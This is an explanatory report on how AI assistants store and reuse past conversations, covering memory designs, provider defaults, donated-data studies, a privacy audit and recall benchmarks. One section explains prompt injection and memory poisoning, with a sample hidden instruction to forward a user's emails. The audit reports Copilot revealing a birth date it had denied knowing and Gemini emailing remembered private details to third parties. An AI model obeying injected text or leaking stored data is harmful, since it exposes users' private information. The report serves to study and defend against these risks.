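# How much past context an AI assistant should use by default

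## How does past context reach an assistant's answer?

An AI assistant is a program built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text in response to text. People use assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for advice, writing and planning, and increasingly to act for them in email, calendars and files. Early assistants began every conversation with no information from previous ones. Most current assistants have cross-session memory, which is any information an assistant keeps from one conversation and can use in a later one. This may be a few facts about the user, a profile, or the old conversations themselves. Cross-session memory saves people from repeating themselves, but it also creates a growing body of personal information that the model can bring up in the wrong setting or an attacker can get at. For anyone who never opens the settings page, the provider's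 default determines how much the assistant keeps and uses.

### The context window

Talking to a language model does not change it. Training fixes the model's internal numbers, and each answer then depends on those numbers and the text in the request. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tells developers that each text generation request is "independent and stateless". Even within a single conversation, the model can make sense of a follow-up question only because the software around it resends the earlier messages at every turn. Developers can leave the resending to OpenAI's servers, but the company still bills them for all the earlier text each time.

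Everything in a request has to fit into the context window. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, defines the window as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. It compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the text the model learned from in training. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Several recent Claude models accept a million tokens, enough for several novels.

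*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons not to paste everything a user has ever said into even a large context window. A history that grows for months eventually outgrows any window, and the useful part may be tiny. If a user mentions being vegetarian, spends hours on programming, then asks about dinner, the one fact that matters is buried under thousands of tokens of code. Models also recall things less reliably as the text gets longer, even when it fits in the window, an effect engineers call context rot. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* traces this partly to the architecture, in which the model relates every token to every other, so doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs. Models also see fewer long texts than short ones in training. The decline is gradual, and models stay capable at great length.

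So anything an assistant "remembers" sits outside the model, in ordinary storage, until some piece of software puts it back into the window.

### Writing, retrieving and using

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, a study of attacks on assistants, set out the process in two lines of notation. Let M be the store of memories. In a conversation the user supplies an input U = (q, d), where q is what the user types and d is any material that comes with it, such as an attached document or a linked web page. A memory writer, W, looks at the input and at the existing store and produces new entries, which join the store:

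M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

The symbol ∪ means "combined with", and M′ is the store after the conversation. Some time later the user opens a new conversation with a new input, U′. A retriever, R, uses that input to select entries from the store. The language model, G, then generates the answer, y, from the new input and the selected entries together:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

Suppose that in March a user asks, "I'm vegetarian, what can I order at a steakhouse?" The writer stores "User is vegetarian". In May the same user asks, "Any ideas for dinner?" If the retriever returns the stored entry, the model has both the entry and the question in its window and can suggest a lentil curry. If the writer never stored the fact, or the retriever didn't return it, the model has only the dinner question and may well suggest chicken. The model can also fail to use the entry when it is in the window.

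The union sign is a simplification, because taken literally it means that memory only grows, while working systems also clean it up. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes a loop of writing, managing and reading, where managing covers summarising, removing duplicates, settling contradictions and deleting. Du also points out that stored entries shape the assistant's answers, which in turn shape what gets stored next, so one bad entry can do damage for a long time.

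The simplest way to control these steps is with fixed rules, such as fetching ten entries, summarising every so many turns, or dropping records after so many days. These rules are predictable and easy to debug, but they don't adjust to what the conversation is about. Developers can instead give the model memory tools and let it choose when to store or search, though how well this works depends on how well the model follows its instructions. Du also covers systems that learn a memory policy through reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards the model for good results. These policies can be more sophisticated than hand-written rules but take far more resources to produce. Developers can also have a separate program monitor the conversation and write to the memory store, so that the model answering the user never touches it.

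### Four ways to store the past

In *Trojan Hippo*, Das, Piet and colleagues (2026) built an email assistant and ran it with each of four memory systems, chosen to represent the main designs in use. Each system handles the steakhouse remark differently.

With **full history in the window**, all past conversation stays in the window and there is no separate store. When the window overflows, the software cuts the oldest text. In May the March remark about meat is still there word for word, provided the user has not talked too much since, though the model has to find it among two months of other text. After enough further conversation the remark is cut, and the assistant suggests chicken again. Some systems delay the loss by summarising the oldest text instead of cutting it. But each round of summarising drops details that came up only once, such as the remark about meat, a problem Du calls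 summarisation drift. In Du's illustration, an assistant handles 50 exchanges a day, and a week's history goes through at least three rounds of summarising. An important instruction from the first day may survive the first round and be gone by the third.

A **saved memory** is a separate written note about the user, made at the user's request or by the assistant itself. In the version that Das and colleagues tested, the assistant had instructions to add a line to its list whenever the user asked it to "remember", "store" or "save" something. At every turn, the software placed the whole list in the system prompt, the block of standing instructions that comes before the user's words, so there was nothing for a retriever to select. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the prompt as p = [M ‖ q], where M is the entire memory store and q is the question that follows it, and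 reports that many deployed systems work this way.

When a user asks an assistant to remember something, it can save a note to a list that is added in full to the context window of every conversation. A user who said "remember that I'm vegetarian" then gets a vegetarian curry when they ask for a dinner recipe, but the note is also included when they ask about tax law or a broken printer. If the user only mentioned being vegetarian in passing while asking about a steakhouse, no note is saved, because they didn't ask for one. The list is short, and users can read it. A memory summary, which is a profile that the provider's system writes and updates from many past conversations, can also be added in full. It may include passing remarks, but which ones depends on the model that writes the summary.

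**Similarity search over past chats.** The system stores past conversations and searches them. *Trojan Hippo* describes a version that splits them into chunks of 512 characters, about a long paragraph, and computes an embedding for each. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents what a text is about, and related texts get similar lists. One of the models described in OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* produces 1,536 numbers per text by default. If it produced only two, each text could be plotted as a point on a map, with recipes near restaurant reviews and far from tax forms.

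To search, the software computes an embedding for the user's new message and scores each stored chunk by how close its embedding is to the message's, usually with cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists of numbers. In "top-k" retrieval, it then puts the k highest-scoring chunks in the window. The designer chooses k, and Das and colleagues used eight. Unless the designer adds a minimum score, top-k retrieval always returns k chunks, even when nothing in the store is relevant to the question.

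"Any ideas for dinner?" resembles other talk of food, so the search has a fair chance of returning the steakhouse chunk. If the user had mentioned being vegetarian while shopping for shoes without leather, eight chunks about last month's pasta might crowd out that remark. Du describes the difficulty as finding the most useful records when the search finds the most similar ones. The user's own words are also often a poor query. "Why did that crash?" should bring up the crash log from two sessions ago, which may look nothing like the question. Some systems have a model rewrite the query first, or send several queries and merge the results.

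**A second model can extract facts to store.** Mem0, a system by Chhikara and colleagues, has a language model read each new pair of messages along with ten earlier messages and a running summary, and extract facts worth keeping. For each fact, the system finds the ten most similar stored memories, and the model then chooses whether to add the fact, update an existing memory, delete a memory that the fact contradicts, or do nothing. In the *Trojan Hippo* set-up, the ten stored facts closest to the user's message go into the context window at each turn.

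This design catches the steakhouse remark without a request. If the user reports in April that they have started eating fish, the model compares the new fact with the old one and should update it, which a search over raw chats would not do. But extraction loses the context of a remark. Someone who says "I'm vegetarian this month, I lost a bet" could be permanently recorded as "User is vegetarian".

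Du finds that production systems mostly combine designs, so the same assistant may load a short list every time and also search old conversations.

### Loaded context, reachable context and the default

Loaded context is the past information the model receives in a conversation. Reachable context is all the past information the assistant could fetch in that conversation, whether or not it does. The two are the same when the software always loads a complete list and the assistant has no other source. With search, reachable context can also include information that is never loaded.

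*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) reports an experiment in which forty people kept a diary with an AI companion for four months. Each session used one of seven memory conditions, chosen at random. One supplied only a summary of earlier conversations. Three added the most important 10, 50 or 100 per cent of past turns to the context window, and three added ten turns retrieved from those same pools. Loading every past turn took 22 times as much input as the summary alone. Searching every past turn and loading ten took 2.1 times as much as the summary, or about a tenth of the input needed to load them all.

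The gap between what an assistant can reach and what its context window holds can widen further if the model runs the searches itself. Anthropic describes a "just in time" approach in which the assistant holds only pointers, such as file paths, stored queries and links, and opens them with tools as the task requires. Its coding assistant, Claude Code, loads an instruction file at the start and finds other files by searching. This keeps the window small while leaving everything the tools can open within reach. However, exploring takes longer than reading something prepared in advance, and a badly guided assistant can waste its window on fruitless searches.

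"Memory is on by default" therefore bundles together four choices:

- What does the system store? It could keep only notes the user requested, facts a second model extracted, or every word.
- What does it load without being told to?
- What can the assistant reach if it goes looking?
- Does anyone ask the user, and if so, before storing, before searching, or only once when the account is new?

A provider can set these choices separately. One assistant might store every conversation, load none of them, and search them only when the user says "as we discussed last week". Another might store twelve lines and load all twelve every time. A single on/off switch for memory would look the same in both. The last choice matters more where people cannot check the store. Das and colleagues note that vector stores, the databases that hold embeddings, offer users no interface for inspecting their contents.

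### Prompt injection and blast radius

A language model receives both instructions and reading material as text in the window, so an assistant can wrongly follow text in a web page, email or file as an instruction. Text that causes this is called a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares prompt injection to phishing aimed at the AI. In the notation above, the attack enters through d. For example, a recipe page that the user links to while planning dinner might contain a hidden line telling the assistant to forward the user's latest emails. The writer W also takes d as input, so the hidden line might instead plant a false entry in the store. This is memory poisoning, which means causing an assistant to store false or hostile information that affects later conversations.

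Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection can be fully fixed. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can manipulate into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. The centre advises reducing both the risk and the impact.

Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything that can be read, changed or done once an assistant has been manipulated. Daniel Koch of Oasis Security, in Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025), recommends assuming that some injections will succeed and using safeguards outside the model to contain them. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* divides an attack into a source and a sink. The source is a way to influence the system, and the sink is a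 capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party.

When an assistant can send data out, memory increases what an attacker could steal through injected instructions. Loaded context is exposed immediately because it is in the same context window as the attacker's text. Context that the assistant can search is also exposed if the model controls its own searches, because an injected instruction can tell it to run one. For example, if an assistant loads only one line about a user's diet but can choose to search five years of conversations, an attacker could reach all five years.

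## What do today's assistants remember and use by default?

Most of the big consumer assistants now have memory on by default. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of commercial assistants, lists seven products with cross-session memory: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral's assistant, Grok and the companion app Replika. Only Mistral's leaves memory off until the user enables it. The products differ in what they store, search and retain after a deletion, and providers change these settings often. ChatGPT has the longest history, so it shows most clearly how the default expanded.

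### From saved notes to "dreaming"

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 with a small share of free and paying users. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a user who mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish. When the user later wants help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat. From the start of the test, users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details by itself. OpenAI also said it was taking steps to steer ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked.

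The feature launched in April 2024 and later became known as saved memories. Free users had it by September, along with a "Memory updated" notice that OpenAI added after feedback from the test. OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming* lists the faults of that first system. The model wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". The notes also went stale, so a user back home in August could still have a note about an upcoming trip.

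In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a paying user's past conversations as well as the saved notes. Users who had already opted out of memory remained opted out. In June 2025 free users got a version that covered only recent conversations. The paid version used a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" to write a memory summary from the user's chat history, without the user having to say "remember".

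For a year, dreaming supplemented the saved notes. The version OpenAI released in June 2026 can work without them. It also updates old entries, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Paying users in the United States got it first, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other countries and to free users over the following weeks. OpenAI says it could include free users because it had cut the computing needed to serve them roughly fivefold. So free accounts had a smaller memory at least partly because of cost.

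OpenAI says it judges memory on three aims:

- **Carrying context forward.** A user who has discussed their camera before can ask what to buy for "my photography setup" and get compatible products.
- **Following preferences and constraints.** A vegetarian who asks for meal ideas should get vegetarian ones. This aim also covers instructions about memory itself, such as not to bring up a named person again.
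- **Staying current.** Someone who has come home from Singapore should get takeaway suggestions near home.

The company compared saved memories alone (2024), saved memories with the first version of dreaming (2025) and the new system (2026), all on paid accounts. It reports that the new system is better at recalling relevant facts and applying preferences, and that dreaming gives "a substantial lift" on questions where the passage of time matters. In the test of the first aim, the prompt requires a fact about the user, and the model scores by using that fact correctly. Apart from explicit instructions to avoid a subject, none of the three aims covers questions that don't call for a remembered fact, where a good answer leaves it out. The results are therefore good evidence that ChatGPT now remembers more of what it needs, but little evidence of how often it uses a memory it should have left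 out.

### What ChatGPT draws on now

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company's current help page, lists five kinds of source that ChatGPT can draw on: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing directions that the user writes), files in the user's Library, and content from connected apps such as Gmail. Which of these apply depends on the plan and the region. ChatGPT does not search all of them for every response, but looks for past context when it is likely to improve the answer. It can also add remembered details to the web searches it writes, such as the user's location or diet when they want a restaurant.

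Users have more ways to check what an assistant remembers and uses than they did in 2024, though none is complete. The memory summary is high-level, and OpenAI says it may omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary. A list of sources below an answer may show the chat, file or email that contributed to it, but may not show every factor. The option "Don't mention this again" makes future references less likely but doesn't delete the information. Where the option is available, users can return to the older system, which shows its saved notes one by one.

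Several settings narrow what a conversation uses:

- **Temporary chats** never create or update memories. In 2024 they did not use existing ones either. Now the user chooses before the chat starts whether it can draw on existing memories, and cannot change that choice afterwards.
- **Project-only memory** confines a project to itself. Its chats can refer to one another but not to anything outside, and outside chats cannot refer to them.
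- **The main memory switch** stops personalisation but leaves old chats in place. If the user turns memory back on, ChatGPT may build new memories from those chats.

Turning memory off stops personalisation but not every use of past context. OpenAI keeps "limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations", which it says are separate from the personalisation controls. Safety-relevant context may also reach a temporary chat. The help page gives no examples of a high-risk situation and does not say how far back such a use can go. The exception could be justified, since something a person in danger said last week may change what a safe answer is today.

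OpenAI keeps improved memory off in ChatGPT for Healthcare, and in Enterprise accounts with what the company calls a Regulated Workspace, until an administrator makes it available. The business associate agreement, the contract that American health-privacy law requires when a company handles patient records for a medical provider, doesn't cover the feature. OpenAI tells these customers not to enter protected health information while using it. Consumers have the same kind of memory on by default, including when they discuss their own health with ChatGPT.

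### Claude, Gemini and the others

Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* gives the settings for Claude as of November 2026. For Gemini, Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* confirms that memory of past chats is on by default, and other Google pages fill in the rest. The main differences from ChatGPT are these:

| | At the start | What it keeps | What it can draw on | When the user deletes a chat |
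|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT** | On for consumers; improved memory off in regulated workspaces | A summary that updates in the background, or a list of saved notes | Past chats, saved notes, custom instructions, Library files, connected apps | A saved note made from the chat can remain |
| **Claude** | On for individual plans; varies for organisations | Short files, one per topic, written during chats | Topic files, plus a search of past chats on paid plans | Memory entries made from the chat remain |
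| **Gemini** | On for past chats; connected apps off until the user links them | Key details and preferences, plus notes the user saves | Past chats, saved notes, any linked Google apps | Saved notes have their own delete control |

When Claude first gained the ability to look at old conversations, it did so only when the user specifically asked, according to Engadget's *Claude can now reference past chats, if you want it to*. Memory that builds up automatically reached all users, free and paying, in March 2026, according to Syracuse University. That system wrote a summary and refreshed it every 24 hours. Its replacement, which most users had by the end of the summer, writes to memory during the chat, so if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude already has the new date in the next conversation. Claude also shares this memory with Cowork, Anthropic's product for handing over longer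 tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud.

What Claude remembers by default depends on the subject, a distinction the other two companies do not make in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude does not store health, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics and similar subjects unless the user turns on a separate setting. With that setting on, Claude will remember a gluten allergy when it plans meals, and a notice appears each time it saves something of this kind. Claude does not store some information whatever the user chooses, including government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status. Chats in which Claude has used a person's linked financial accounts are also excluded from memory and later searches.

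Between August and November 2026, Anthropic changed several of the finer settings, and each change keeps more context or uses it more widely. In August, according to an earlier version of the same help page, memory was off by default for organisations, and each project had its own separate memory. By November, memory was on by default for members of most organisations created after the end of October, though owners could still turn it off for everyone. Projects now use the user's general memory alongside their own, and Claude can refer to a project's memory in chats outside it unless the user separates the two. Under the August settings, turning memory off for a whole organisation immediately deleted everyone's entries. Now the entries stay in storage while memory is off, and members can't view or delete them, but Claude can use them again if an owner turns memory back on.

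Google separates chat history from the rest of a person's data. By default, Gemini remembers what Google calls "key details and preferences" from past chats. Personal Intelligence, a separate feature introduced in January 2026, gives Gemini access to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) says users turn the feature on themselves and choose which apps to link. Google says Gemini determines for each prompt whether instructions, past chats or linked apps could help. A user who taps "Not now" when Gemini offers Personal Intelligence still has the setting for past chats on, according to Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*, though they could reasonably think they had declined both.

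Copilot has memory on by default and a control for deleting all memories. Meta AI and Perplexity, an AI search service, had long-term memory in early 2026, but Jarin and colleagues dropped both from their audit because the feature disappeared while they were working.

### What ended up in ChatGPT's saved memories

Providers say that users control memory. Two research groups tested how far this was true of ChatGPT by asking people to download and donate their data. OpenAI's export files recorded each saved memory next to the message that triggered it, so the researchers could see what ChatGPT had stored and whether the user had asked for it.

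In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected data from 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. ChatGPT had stored 2,050 memories for 65 of them. The researchers searched the messages that triggered these memories for words such as "remember", "save", "store" and "forget", and found such words for only 84 memories, or 4 per cent. ChatGPT had created the other 96 per cent without being asked.

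Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, did much the same with users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They examined 7,051 memory updates from 766 people and found that 95.36 per cent were automatic. Their search for user requests covered English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and allowed for spelling mistakes. The two studies found almost the same figure in very different populations, so an odd sample is unlikely to explain it. Both methods would miss requests in unusual words, so the true automatic share is probably a little lower. The figure measures only who started the note, not what users expect ChatGPT to store. OpenAI had told users that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, and people may be glad of a note they never requested.

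The contents of the notes are harder to establish, because both groups used a language model to label them. Dash and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the definitions in the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. It labelled 28 per cent of the memories as containing personal data and 7 per cent as containing data in the law's special categories, such as health and religion. By its labels, 35 per cent of participants had health information in memory. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 memories by hand. They agreed with each other 88 per cent of the time but with the model only 74 per cent, so the 28 per cent is a rough estimate. Labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole health figure, so ChatGPT probably did store health information about some participants, although OpenAI had said it was steering ChatGPT away from saving such details unprompted.

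The study found that 52 per cent of memories contained psychological information. The model agreed with the human labels 93 per cent of the time for this category, so the labelling is more reliable here. But the category is very wide. It covers emotions, beliefs, intentions and desires, and "desires" includes any preference or goal. Desires appeared in 73 per cent of the psychological memories and emotions in 14 per cent. Some entries are intimate, such as one recording that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family. But a plain preference would count too, and an assistant that remembered no preferences could do little to personalise its answers.

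Dash and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare each memory with the user's wider history to check whether it was true to what the user had said. GPT-4o rated 77 per cent as directly stated or a fair paraphrase, 14 per cent as reasonable inferences, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. Some memories got low ratings because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see, but in other cases ChatGPT had overreached. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, for example, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which is probably true but not something the user said. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 84 per cent "directly grounded", but the ratings are a better guide because that figure only measures how many of a memory's words also appear somewhere in the user's history.

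Zaman and Hoque used Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to look for personal health information, and found it in 21 per cent of 179,057 conversations and 41 per cent of the memory entries. The second figure conflicts with the privacy risk scores the model gave the same entries. It gave 82 per cent of them the lowest score, which the scoring guide reserves for text with no personal health data, so by that measure at most 18 per cent could contain any. The study's definition of health information may explain part of this discrepancy, because 62 per cent of the supposed health entries were ages, genders or occupations that it classed as background to a medical question.

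The paper argues that memory turns passing symptoms into permanent traits. Its examples, with details altered for privacy, show how that could happen. A user asks about a cough and an evening fever, and the note records that the user "experiences" them, without recording when they stopped. The totals give less support to the idea that memory picks out the most sensitive material. Descriptions of symptoms made up 16 per cent of the health disclosures in conversations and 4 per cent of those in memory. Stigmatised conditions such as mental illness or substance use made up 8 per cent in conversations and 5 per cent in memory. The share of entries that the model scored as high or extreme risk was 3.6 per cent in both. In memory, that came to 256 entries among 766 people, any of which ChatGPT could bring into a later chat.

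Both studies describe the older list of saved memories. Zaman and Hoque note that by September 2026 OpenAI had made the memory summary the default and, as far as they could tell, no longer included memory entries in the export. If so, researchers can't repeat either study on the system most people now use, and have to rely on questioning the assistant instead.

### What five assistants revealed when questioned

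In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, using free accounts and two invented personas. Each persona had 83 attributes, from a name and a home address to medical conditions, debts and drug use. The researchers chose rare values so that a correct answer was unlikely to be a lucky guess. They then ran ordinary-looking conversations in which the persona revealed these details while asking for help with an email or a budget, without ever using a phrase like "remember this". The audit took about 3,800 sessions.

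Next they deleted the chat history and left memory on, to see what the assistant had stored separately. They checked the memory page in the settings and asked the general question that providers suggest, "What do you remember about me?" Then they asked about each attribute separately, such as date of birth, blood type or income, with the prompt "Do you remember my [attribute]? If yes, tell me exactly." An attribute counted as stored if it appeared even once through any of these methods.

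By this measure ChatGPT had stored 67 of the 83 attributes (81 per cent), including 91 per cent of the health attributes. Copilot had stored 40 per cent, Gemini 34 per cent and Claude 31 per cent. One success was enough for an attribute to count, so these figures don't show how reliably an assistant could produce it. ChatGPT answered any single direct question correctly 35 per cent of the time, and Claude about 10 per cent of the time.

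The memory page showed much less than the questions brought out:

| | Attributes on the memory page | Attributes recovered by direct questions | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT** | 39.8% | 71.1% | 31.3 |
| **Claude** | 25.3% | 25.3% | 0 |
| **Copilot** | 0% | 34.9% | 34.9 |
| **Gemini** | 0% | 30.1% | 30.1 |
| **Replika** | 38.6% | 48.2% | 9.6 |
| **Average** | 20.7% | 41.9% | 21.2 |

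The last row explains a figure that the paper words in two ways. The abstract says visible memory reveals "substantially less (around 20% on average)" than the assistants store, which a reader could take to mean that users see only a fifth of it. The introduction says that visible memory reveals 20 per cent less. The measured gap between the memory page and the direct questions was 21.2 percentage points, and the page showed about half of what the questions recovered. The gap varied by product. Claude's page matched its answers, while Copilot and Gemini showed nothing but still answered about a third of the questions correctly at least once.

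Asking the assistant what it remembers, as OpenAI recommends, did not reveal everything. ChatGPT gave 26 attributes in reply to the general question and 59 in reply to direct questions, while Claude gave 5 and 21. The wording of a question sometimes determined whether an assistant disclosed a detail. When the researchers asked Copilot directly for one persona's birth date, it replied that it didn't have it, then gave the date in response to a more manipulative prompt. A user who checks the settings page and then asks the assistant what it remembers therefore can't assume that the answer is complete.

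A second set of conversations tested pasted text. The persona copied in a document or email that contained a phrase such as "remember", then asked for a summary or a rewrite. The assistant could take the phrase as an instruction to store the text. The share of attributes stored rose from 40 to 65 per cent for Copilot, from 31 to 47 per cent for Claude, from 34 to 45 per cent for Gemini and from 81 to 84 per cent for ChatGPT. A word in somebody else's email can therefore override a cautious default for what to save. Claude stored no identifiers, such as email addresses or phone numbers, in the first set of conversations, but it stored half of them in the second.

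The audit used only two personas, and real users don't tell an assistant 83 private facts in about thirteen conversations. It shows what these systems will remember when given private details, but the donated data better show what they remember about ordinary users. A language model, GPT-4.1, judged the answers here too, but it matched human labels on 99 per cent of a 500-answer sample, far better than in the studies of saved memories. Paid accounts may behave differently. Anthropic had replaced Claude's memory system by August, so the Claude figures may describe a product that most people no longer use.

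### What remains after deletion

Removing a fact from an assistant usually takes more than one step. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and then to remove it from the summary, files, archived chats and connected apps if it also appears there. The company may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. If a user turns off the setting that lets ChatGPT refer to chat history, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days.

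Under Claude's old daily summary, deleting a conversation also removed it from memory. The topic files that replaced the summary remain after the chats they came from are deleted, and the user has to delete them separately. One argument for this design is that people tidy up old chats without meaning to erase everything the assistant learned from them. But a person who deletes a chat because of what it contained may well assume that the information is gone.

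In the last stage of their audit, Jarin and colleagues deleted all the chats and memories they could, waited 48 hours and asked the same direct questions again. When the conversations had contained no memory cues, ChatGPT still answered 26.7 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 35 per cent when only the chats had been deleted. Its answers included a persona's ulcerative colitis, their estrangement from their parents and the approval of their work visa. Replika answered 13.4 per cent correctly and Claude 0.6 per cent. Gemini answered none correctly, although the researchers could delete only its chats because its option to delete all memories was unavailable.

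Copilot's results are the strangest. It answered 24.8 per cent of questions correctly before the researchers deleted its memories and 23.8 per cent afterwards, so deletion seemed to have almost no effect. In the accounts with pasted text, its score fell from 33.3 per cent to 1.9 per cent after deletion. A delete button that works in only some accounts would be a serious fault, but with so few accounts it is hard to tell whether the cause was a fault, a delay or a quirk of the test.

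Delay could also explain much of the ChatGPT result. OpenAI says deletions take time to spread through its systems, and some of its own deadlines run to 30 days. The test after 48 hours shows that deletion is slow. Repeating the questions after five weeks would show whether ChatGPT eventually stops using the deleted information. The delay matters to anyone who shares an account or device, because the assistant may tell the next person what the last one deleted.

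The audit's final test examined whether an assistant would leak personal details outside the account by email. Of the five assistants, only Gemini would send an email by itself during the experiment, so the researchers tested it alone, with all its memory turned on and after the conversations with pasted text. They counted a leak when the recipient's inbox received a detail about the persona that nobody had mentioned in the current conversation. This happened in 31.9 per cent of attempts, and 59 of the 83 attributes leaked at least once, including a home address, a mother's maiden name and emergency treatment after a miscarriage. Identifiers such as passport and card numbers leaked less often, at a rate of about 10 per cent.

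The researchers wrote prompts to draw out particular attributes and describe the test as a proof of concept, so the 31.9 per cent is not the chance that an everyday email from Gemini will expose something private. The test does show that Gemini could put a fact from an old conversation into a message to someone else without the user mentioning it again. For most of these attributes, any safeguards Gemini had did not reliably prevent this.

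## How much does more past context improve the help people get?

Most researchers who test whether past context improves an assistant's help ask it questions about old conversations and count the right answers. Some check whether it uses an old fact without being reminded of it, such as that a user is vegetarian when they ask for dinner ideas. A few ask users how satisfied they are. These measures can give different results. The best systems now recall old facts very well but are much worse at applying them, and in a four-month experiment better recall made almost no difference to satisfaction.

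### Recall when somebody asks

Most of the research uses two recall tests, LoCoMo and LongMemEval. LoCoMo, from 2024, uses conversations that span weeks or months. According to *T-Mem* (2026), LoCoMo's questions ask for a fact that a speaker stated once, a combination of facts from several sessions, the time of an event, or an answer that draws on a speaker's character or general knowledge. LongMemEval has 500 questions, with histories of around 490 turns.

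The best systems score close to 100 per cent on both LongMemEval and LoCoMo. The one in *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) answers 95.6 per cent of LongMemEval and 93.6 per cent of LoCoMo correctly, and its LongMemEval score stayed above 92 per cent with each of eight language models. Smaller models in other set-ups do much worse. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 66 per cent on LongMemEval with the best memory system and about 67 per cent with the whole history in its context window.

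*MemTrace* (2026) measures how far recall drops as a history grows. When Gemini 3 Flash had the history in its context window, its recall fell from 52 per cent early on to 33 per cent later. It did worst on questions about how something had changed over time, where its recall fell from 32 to 11 per cent.

None of this tests whether an assistant applies a fact without a reminder. For example, a remark about avoiding leather shoes may be relevant to a request for recipes, even though the two look unrelated. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) adds such problems to LoCoMo, and every method it compares scored far lower on them. In *JustMem* (2026), a model with the full text in its window got 57 per cent on LoCoMo and 22 per cent on the new problems. The text included the relevant remark both times, so missing information can't explain the drop. The JustMem system reached 63 per cent on the new problems, about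 twice the score of its nearest rival, so better design can recover much of the loss.

### Four months with a diary companion

The diary experiment by Sumida and colleagues measured both recall and satisfaction under seven randomly assigned memory conditions. The companion, "Luke", ran on OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-mini model from November 2025 to February 2026. Participants wrote about 2,000 words of English a month on any subject they liked and rated each session from 1 to 7. They held 1,872 sessions in all. The condition varied from session to session, so each participant used Luke with different amounts of memory.

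Every condition included a running summary of up to 150 words, and six of them also included past turns, either loaded outright or found by search. From the ratings, the researchers excluded nine people who gave nearly the same score every time and two whose text looked templated or AI-written, which left 1,270 sessions from 29 people. They then measured each rating in standard deviations from that person's average, so that generous and harsh raters counted alike.

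| What Luke received | Recall on existing tests | Satisfaction (standard deviations) | Input tokens, relative to summary | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 19.7% | +0.02 | 1.0 | 1.93 |
| Summary + top 10% of turns | 40.4% | +0.05 | 2.9 | 2.00 |
| Summary + top 50% of turns | 65.9% | +0.02 | 11.9 | 2.52 |
| Summary + all turns | 70.1% | −0.04 | 22.0 | 3.27 |
| Summary + ten found in top 10% | 40.6% | +0.04 | 2.3 | 2.03 |
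| Summary + ten found in top 50% | 61.0% | −0.04 | 2.5 | 2.03 |
| Summary + ten found in all turns | 63.7% | −0.02 | 2.1 | 2.13 |

Recall was more than three times as high with the full history as with the summary, but mean satisfaction in every condition stayed within 0.06 standard deviations of its level in the summary-only sessions. Including the people who had been excluded did not change the satisfaction result. Slower replies were not associated with lower ratings, so delays probably did not cancel out a benefit from the extra context.

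Sessions that loaded the full history also kept using more tokens, reaching 5.8 times their first-month level by the fourth month. Searching all past turns gave most of the gain in recall with far fewer tokens, and token use in those sessions grew by a factor of only 1.4 over the same period.

### Why better recall changed so little

One reason is that memory rarely came up. The researchers used a language model to search the transcripts for references to earlier sessions, and people checked the results. They confirmed 147, about 1.4 per cent of user turns. In 73 of these, the user either asked whether Luke remembered something or repeated something they had said before. In 66, Luke brought up the past unprompted, and in the other eight, the user commented on Luke's memory. The search relied on explicit phrases such as "as I mentioned", so it missed cases where an old fact would have helped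 but nobody referred to it.

Luke also made little use of the facts it had. The researchers took 72 moments when users had referred to the past and wrote 316 factual questions about what the users were referring to. With the full history in its context window, the model answered 78.8 per cent of the questions correctly, but in conversation it mentioned only 7.9 per cent of the same facts. For example, when one user planned to relax with the music Luke had recommended, Luke replied warmly but didn't name any of the music, although the same model listed the artists when asked directly.

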